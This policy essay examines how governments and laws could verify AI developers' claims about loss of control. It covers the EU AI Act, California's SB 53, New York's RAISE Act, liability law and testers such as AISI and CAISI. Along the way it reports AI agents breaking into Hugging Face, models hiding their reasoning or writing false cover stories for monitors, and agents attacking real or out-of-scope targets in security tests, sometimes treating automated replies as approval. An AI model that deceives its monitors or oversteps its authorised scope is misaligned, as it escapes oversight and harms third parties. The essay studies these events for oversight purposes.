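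Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, though, and outsiders may not see training begin. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replies that someone would probably blow the whistle on a faked pause. Tech Trenches, though hostile, offers a better reason to believe that Anthropic changed its schedule. The company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

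According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. The essay a month later added alignment as a reason. Both can be true, but only alignment bears directly on whether the model would stay under its developer's control. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling new models, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

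The six-week delay went beyond what Anthropic's conditional pledge plainly required, so in this case the company seems to have done better than it promised. Such voluntary restraint is welcome, but people can't rely on it, because the company could also have chosen not to wait.

### Why an admission counts for more than a boast

A statement is better evidence when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Developers have a strong incentive to call their tests secure, whether or not they are. Suppose a listener initially thinks a developer's tests are as likely to be secure as insecure. Suppose also that 95% of developers with secure tests would call them secure, and so would 80% of those with insecure tests, some because they don't know their tests are insecure. Hearing the claim should raise the listener's confidence that the tests are secure only from 50% to about 54% (0.95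 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)).

An admission is stronger evidence than an assurance. Perhaps half of the developers whose agents had broken into another company would admit it, but hardly any developer would confess to a break-in that never happened. If 1% of developers with no break-in reported one by mistake, a listener who started from even odds that there had been a break-in should now be about 98% sure of it (0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.01)). False admissions are rare because an admission invites lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and a company with nothing to admit has no reason to risk them.

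By this standard, Anthropic's disclosure in July deserves more credit than OpenAI's. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so the company might have kept quiet without being found out. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in their evidence. OpenAI did then publish a long and embarrassing chronology, including the decision of 27 June, which outsiders would have found very hard to discover.

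A developer's admission is more credible when it goes against the developer's interest, but that doesn't make the rest of the document credible. OpenAI admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but its claim to have since fixed the problem serves its interest and needs separate evidence. The developer also chooses how to frame the disclosure and what to leave out. In the title of its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the two companies as partnering to address a security incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's later report left out the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account was more technical.

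Warnings about future AI are harder to interpret than admissions about past events, because it is unclear whether a warning harms the speaker's interests. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that strengthens its market position. Amodei gives this criticism some support when he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. He is explaining how good behaviour can spread through an industry. But if responsible behaviour attracts staff and customers, an observer can't treat it simply as a sacrifice.

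He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches cites the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June. Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a good part of its several-month lead as a result. A sacrifice like that would make the warnings more credible, though the estimate is the company's own.

Tech Trenches argues for commercial motives mainly from timing. Anthropic published a warning about AI that builds itself three days after filing confidentially to sell shares, released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and published Part 2 eleven days after the shares began trading. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that launches a product or raises money every three weeks will always be within eleven days of one or the other, even if it picks the dates of its warnings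 at random. The author concedes that he can't prove the timing was deliberate.

His comparison of what Anthropic asked for in public and in private is more telling. He writes that the industry draft the company was promoting in October would have let the government seek to halt a model only if there was an immediate danger of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The law that Amodei described six weeks later would be far stricter. Perhaps Anthropic changed its mind, or perhaps it expected Congress to accept less than its readers would. Supporting an actual strict bill, the test that Charlie Bullock proposed, would commit the company more than either document does.

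It is unclear from share prices what the warnings cost. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Part 2 appeared, but Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's share indexes had to buy them that day. Six days earlier, the shares had slipped below their initial offering price, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A less controlled warning appeared the same day as that fall, this time from people who knew the companies' unreleased models, but nothing shows that it caused the fall.

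### What insiders report about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

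In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the account of how the models behaved. A week later, VandeHei and Allen wrote that Amodei's essay had confirmed some of the reporting, since he said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining. His statement confirms the delays, but not the claim that the models were beyond control.

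The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many employees "many" means, or how many of the two dozen had worked with the models directly. Employees who hold shares could lose money from such a story, which makes it more credible, but anonymity protects them from most of the other consequences of speaking. The account is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra could evade monitors when told to. The insiders also say that models sometimes do this without being asked, which would be considerably worse. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Testimony under their own names would be stronger evidence, as would the test records.

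Mills also reports a debate over whether the companies should stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally, to help build products for customers. This would keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, but it would do little to prevent loss of control, since the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The public would also have less information about the most capable systems. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so these systems might never get one.

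## What can the law make developers show?

A government can require developers to report even on models they never release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use. The European Union's AI Act gives officials far more power to inspect a company, but it mainly covers models on the market.

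### What four sets of rules demand

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The usual threshold is $10^{25}$ calculations in training, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks they must address.

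A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's because it includes cases where regaining control would not be very difficult. A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It publishes summaries of them only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

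SB 53 relies more on publication. Developers with revenue above \$500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ calculations must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company evades its oversight. The duty to report incidents is narrower, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so California could have demanded a report only if the breach fell into this second category, which is debatable.

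New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's text but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final compromise dropped this ban, which California's law also lacks.

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, come closest to prior approval. A company must assess a public service that could influence opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which in practice tests the service first. Under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Most of the testing concerns political and other harmful content, so a model could pass and still break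 out of a sandbox. A Chinese governance framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control but isn't binding.

| | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | Framework and a risk report on each model | Framework, model reports, summaries of internal risks | Framework and model reports | Security assessment, mostly of content |
| Who receives it | AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal risks and incidents | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberspace Administration |
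| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Much the same as in California | Names and numbers of registered services |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Set by general cybersecurity rules |
| Power to inspect or stop | Both | Neither, under this law | No power to block a release | Both, for public services |
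| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations | Depends on other laws |

### From a risk report to a fine

Suppose the developer of Model M has signed the Code and wants to sell the model in Europe. The developer assesses the chance that M will act outside its authorised network, decides the chance is acceptable, and sends the AI Office its report. It doesn't need to wait for an answer. Even if the Office never objects, that doesn't mean it agrees.

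If officials have doubts, they can send a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. Officials may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards, under a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

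If a developer's answers are inadequate, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the machines that run the model. It can demand all the access that employees have, and more. It can also make the developer stop logging what the inspectors do, which should make it harder for the company to learn which tests they use and prepare its next model for those tests.

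If the evaluation shows that M can reach outside computers, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. In an emergency, it can keep M off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. If the Commission intends to impose a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. A company with €50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion, based on the maximum fines in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission must protect trade secrets throughout, so the public might learn of the decision without seeing much of the evidence.

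### How far the first case has gone

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright and training data. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

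On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss incidents of loss of control. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

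On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. No further step in the case is publicly known. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no sanction.

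Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

The companies may also have a defence. In the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. That could cover the OpenAI prototype that led the July attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the courts agree,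 the law would apply only after the sandbox had failed, and assurance that tests are properly contained has to come before then.

Another government can also delay testing. European officials waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and one official admitted that it could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

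### Would prior approval be different?

None of these laws has officials declare that a model will stay under control. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but it can reopen it if the developer gave incomplete information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. In California, a developer can comply with a framework that tolerates a lot of risk. Registration in China is a form of permission, but it covers a public service's content, not what agents do inside a laboratory.

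Officials are less careful when they speak to the public. Regnier said that the safeguards in the AI Act mean "you can feel safe at home in Europe". This was a rather bold reassurance, because in November Virkkunen's officials were still trying to count the incidents.

Medicines regulators do make this kind of judgement. In the United States, a company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. To sell the drug, the company must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The FDA can examine patients' data and inspect trial sites, and it publishes much of its reasoning when it approves a new drug. The company produces most of the evidence, but one public body checks it, decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its decision to the public.

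Amodei has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Altman prefers lighter regulation, arguing that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI. Drug regulators also accept some side effects, but under prior approval they, rather than the seller, decide how many are acceptable.

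Copying the control on early drug trials would fill the most obvious gap in AI law, because the breaches of 2026 happened during tests. The approval would be much harder to copy. A drug trial measures the outcomes that matter, in patients fairly similar to those who will take the drug. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, just as it could for failures after 3,000 clean runs of an AI model. Regulators accept that uncertainty because doctors report cases after the launch and the agency can withdraw the drug, but an irreversible loss of control over AI would leave no time to withdraw the model.

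An AI regulator would therefore have to judge the strength of a safety case, and Westover and Sheffield's objection to a "stamp of approval" would apply if officials couldn't tell a good case from a bad one. They could at least refuse a developer that had no case, which California's officials can't do under SB 53.

### One document for the law, another for use

Disclosure laws are useful only if the document the government receives describes what the company really does. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's does because, he notes in thezvi, the company wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy "for real".

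When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, long before this criticism, it described the scaling policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that could go beyond the law or differ from it. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but a problem remains. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its compliance framework, so Anthropic's lawyers have a strong reason to put only safe promises there and leave the ambitious ones in the scaling policy, which the company can rewrite. The public might then judge Anthropic by promises that California can't enforce.

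California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, in any setting, about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to follow its scaling policy and didn't, the state's attorney general might be able to sue. But if Anthropic openly weakened the policy, it would not be making a false statement.

OpenAI's legal document names loss of control as a risk more plainly than its Preparedness Framework does, so the legal document isn't always the weaker one. Regulators could ask for both documents and the records of a release decision, then check which document the staff had followed. The AI Office can already demand such records.

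### What liability adds

Liability law lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation, but it doesn't require a developer to show anything in advance. Khan points out that the laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. Several judges have let such lawsuits go past the first stage. Executives can also be personally liable.

Lawsuits can bring evidence into the open. A plaintiff can demand internal messages and question staff under oath, without waiting for a regulator to become suspicious. For instance, Hugging Face could ask who advised against stopping OpenAI's test on 27 June, and why. American courts often judge carelessness by a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if

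$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose stopping the test would have cost \$1 million, and there was a 10% chance of a break-in that would do \$50 million of damage. The expected loss would be \$5 million, so going on would have been negligent. (All three figures are invented.)

The rule also shows a limit of fault-based liability, the kind Amodei supports. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even if its agents did great damage. Strict liability would make it pay anyway. The EU has shelved planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable. Four members of the European Parliament, including a lead negotiator of the AI Act, warn that this has left a gap.

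Zuckerberg and Sacks rely on the fear of lawsuits to make developers careful. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but say it isn't enough on its own. Their argument is better for irreversible harm, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested and there may be no courts left after the worst catastrophes.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed getting round this by charging companies for near misses. If a breach that did \$1 million of damage had a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a \$20 trillion disaster, a court would add punitive damages of \$200 million (\$20 trillion ÷ 100,000). The developer would then pay for the risk before a disaster could destroy the company. But nobody knows how to establish that probability, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, whereas here they would be 200 times. Liability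 might work well for breaches like those of 2026, but courts or a new law would have to go much further for it to be enough for irreversible harm.

### Who may write the American rules?

Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026, so the American duties to report on loss of control come from the states. Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under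 which federal rules would override some state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has worked faster than the courts against state AI bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader.

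Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, lead the main legislative effort in the House of Representatives. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California and New York laws, so the bill's effect on them would depend heavily on what "new" means.

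Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for small businesses. His group estimates the federal savings from preemption at about \$600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast AI will spread. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia replied that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Loss of control is plainly such a risk, so he and Schruers may disagree less about who should regulate it than about whether states should wait until Congress does.

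Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. It would override only weaker state laws, so somebody would have to decide which laws are weaker. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state that allowed 15 days and let its officials inspect the models could reasonably claim to protect people better.

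## Can governments judge what they are shown?

Whoever writes the American rules, someone in government will have to read what developers submit and judge whether it is true. Three public bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but can't require developers to provide them. Neither can the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The EU's AI Office can demand a great deal from developers, but mostly after a model has reached the market.

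### Money, skill and access

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year. In October the British government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI gets \$10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which is about an eighth of AISI's budget. Karpf mentions salaries of \$400,000 for entry-level staff at Anthropic. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computers, and AISI's would pay for about 200. The European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that included lawyers and economists.

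Pay is not the only thing that attracts researchers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had recruited from Google DeepMind and Oxford within months of its founding in 2023, and its publications suggest considerable skill. It has run attacks on the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own agents, which requires access to more than a finished model. It has also shown that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so a developer that sets a low limit will understate what its model can do.

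CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. It may therefore know much more than one would expect from its budget. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* lists CAISI's core work as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

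| | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department | No permanent legal standing | The AI Act |
| Access before release | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No general right to test |
| Who can end the access | The developer and, in practice, the US government | The developer | Nobody lawfully once a model is on the EU market, though US export controls have delayed it |
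| Power to stop a model | None | None of its own | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, through the Commission |

Britain lost some of its access in September. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked whether this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate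 AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

British testers therefore need permission from the developer and, in practice, from the US government. Officials in London have threatened AI companies with legislation to ensure transparency, but a British law wouldn't bind the US government.

The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If an official announced that a model had passed, the public would not know what the test required. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the public would need that kind of faith in the government to accept the result of an unpublished test.

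### What AISI found, and what went wrong

In July, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. AISI was running the agents on cybersecurity challenges, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off, to see what the models could do at their best. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm, according to the technical report that Willison quotes.

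These numbers don't show that Mythos 5 is more than eight times as likely to misbehave as GPT-5.6 Sol, because that depends on how many runs each model had, and one run could produce several actions. AISI was also unsure how far the model recognised that its targets were real. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's report lists five possible contributing factors, one of which is that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do online. It could therefore be argued that the agents had broken no rule. But the runs did show that Anthropic's model would act against real targets in another organisation's tests, so flaws in the tests Anthropic had used could not fully explain its earlier breaches.

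The incident is also evidence about the tester. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had publicly linked its own agents to the Hugging Face breach. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. It published its findings a week later, on 4 August, so it too would have missed the 72-hour deadline in the invented assurance about Model M. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That may well have been accurate at the time, but it was out of date within eight months.

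AISI moved its next test of this kind into a simulation. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave the model a security task with a limited scope and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

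AISI then tightened the instructions, explicitly limiting the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets that weren't on the list. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator could not have relied on the model to get permission before doing anything drastic.

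These results seem to conflict with the fall in flagged misbehaviour that OpenAI reported when it launched Astra. Both could be accurate, since a model may behave better in coding work and worse in security tests with its classifiers off. Outside testers are useful partly because they choose different situations to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

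AISI considers the main limit on its results to be that Astra may have known it was in a simulation. In April, the institute had found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could work out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. Astra might have behaved better or worse against real targets. AISI says only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them. AISI published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, which was too late to inform the first customers.

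The institute's hardest test failed in a different way. In its present form, it can't show whether the next model is more capable, because two models have already succeeded in every run they finished. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The error probably made the test easier, but it can't account for the gap between the new models and the old one if all of them started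 with the same access. AISI says that even the two new models can probably do more than it measured.

AISI has not always told the public which products its findings concern. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported early in 2026 that AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. Testers had got round the safeguards of every model, but customers couldn't tell whose safeguards were weakest. AISI has since named the models in its most important results. CAISI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

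### Governments have their own stakes

The Trump administration has a motive to prefer good news about American AI models, because it treats winning the race with China as a priority for national security and the economy. Its concern about the race is serious, since limits that bound only American companies could hand the lead to a government that would not accept them. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. He said his government would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice, and that the country would keep its lead "safely and responsibly", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

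CAISI's appointments raise more specific doubts. In April the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked, although he had given up shares in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been standing in. The concern about Burns had some basis, since he would have been judging a former employer. But a government that rejects everyone with such ties will struggle to hire people who understand frontier models.

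In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others say that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, ABC News reported, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, and David Sacks, who opposes binding rules, co-chairs the advisers' council.

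Officials have also judged developers on grounds that have little to do with control. On 1 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, said "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later the Pentagon repeated that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label it had applied in March after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. Lutnick was rewarding cooperation and the Pentagon was punishing a refusal, and neither offered evidence about whether Anthropic's models would stay under human control.

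Military and intelligence uses of AI can also give governments a conflict of interest. A model that can break into a defended network is a danger to the public, but it could also be useful to the state. An agency that discovers this ability may have good reasons to keep the details secret, and also a reason to want the model finished. CAISI's announcement says that its agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", so the centre collects information to help the country compete as well as for safety.

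Britain has milder versions of the same conflicts. The government renamed AISI in February 2025 to emphasise security, and on the same day announced work with its defence laboratory and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". A tester shouldn't aim to boost confidence, because some honest findings will reduce it. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, has since become an adviser to Anthropic, which official advice on the appointment describes as a stakeholder of the government (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

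None of this shows that AISI softened a result. It has published unflattering findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and about itself. But Parliament has had trouble arranging a meeting with it. In September, a committee complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Dependence on American models may influence British policy as well as British testing. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finland-led call for mandatory testing before release, but Britain did not. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, said AISI's special access was partly why the government would want to stay in step with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He thought Britain should have signed anyway. The EU's AI Office also has mixed duties, because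 it both promotes European AI and enforces the rules.

### Models from abroad, and models anyone can download

A government that tests a foreign company's model can describe what it found, but it usually can't see how the company uses the model at home. The summer's breaches began in the developers' tests, which AISI had no right to inspect, even though an accident in California could reach a server in Leeds.

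Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so testers don't need permission and nobody can withdraw their access. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, and found it behind the leading American closed models on cyber capability. Governments can test these models freely, but they can't recall downloaded copies or make every user keep a monitor running.

AISI found that recent open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the current gap holds, an open model with similar cyber skills could be available to download between January and April 2027. It would not have OpenAI's classifiers, and OpenAI could not switch it off, so an assurance that relied on those safeguards would not apply to it.

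### A pact, a dialogue and a network

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The last describes a feeling more than a duty, and a government might produce that feeling by reassurance alone.

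The compact is still a proposal. Burnham set it out on 30 November, and AISI is to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he hopes for agreement at the summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. By then, based on AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models, open models should have passed today's best closed ones in cyber capability. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

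In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, the broadcaster Andrew Marr supports the aim but doubts that Britain can achieve it. He says control "can't come from one country, certainly not this one", because Trump isn't interested and any pact would need China too. Burnham isn't proposing to halt development, so Marr's warning that a halt would let China leap ahead doesn't apply to the compact. His point about membership is harder to answer, because if the United States stayed out, the promise that independent experts can check developers wouldn't cover most of the companies that need checking.

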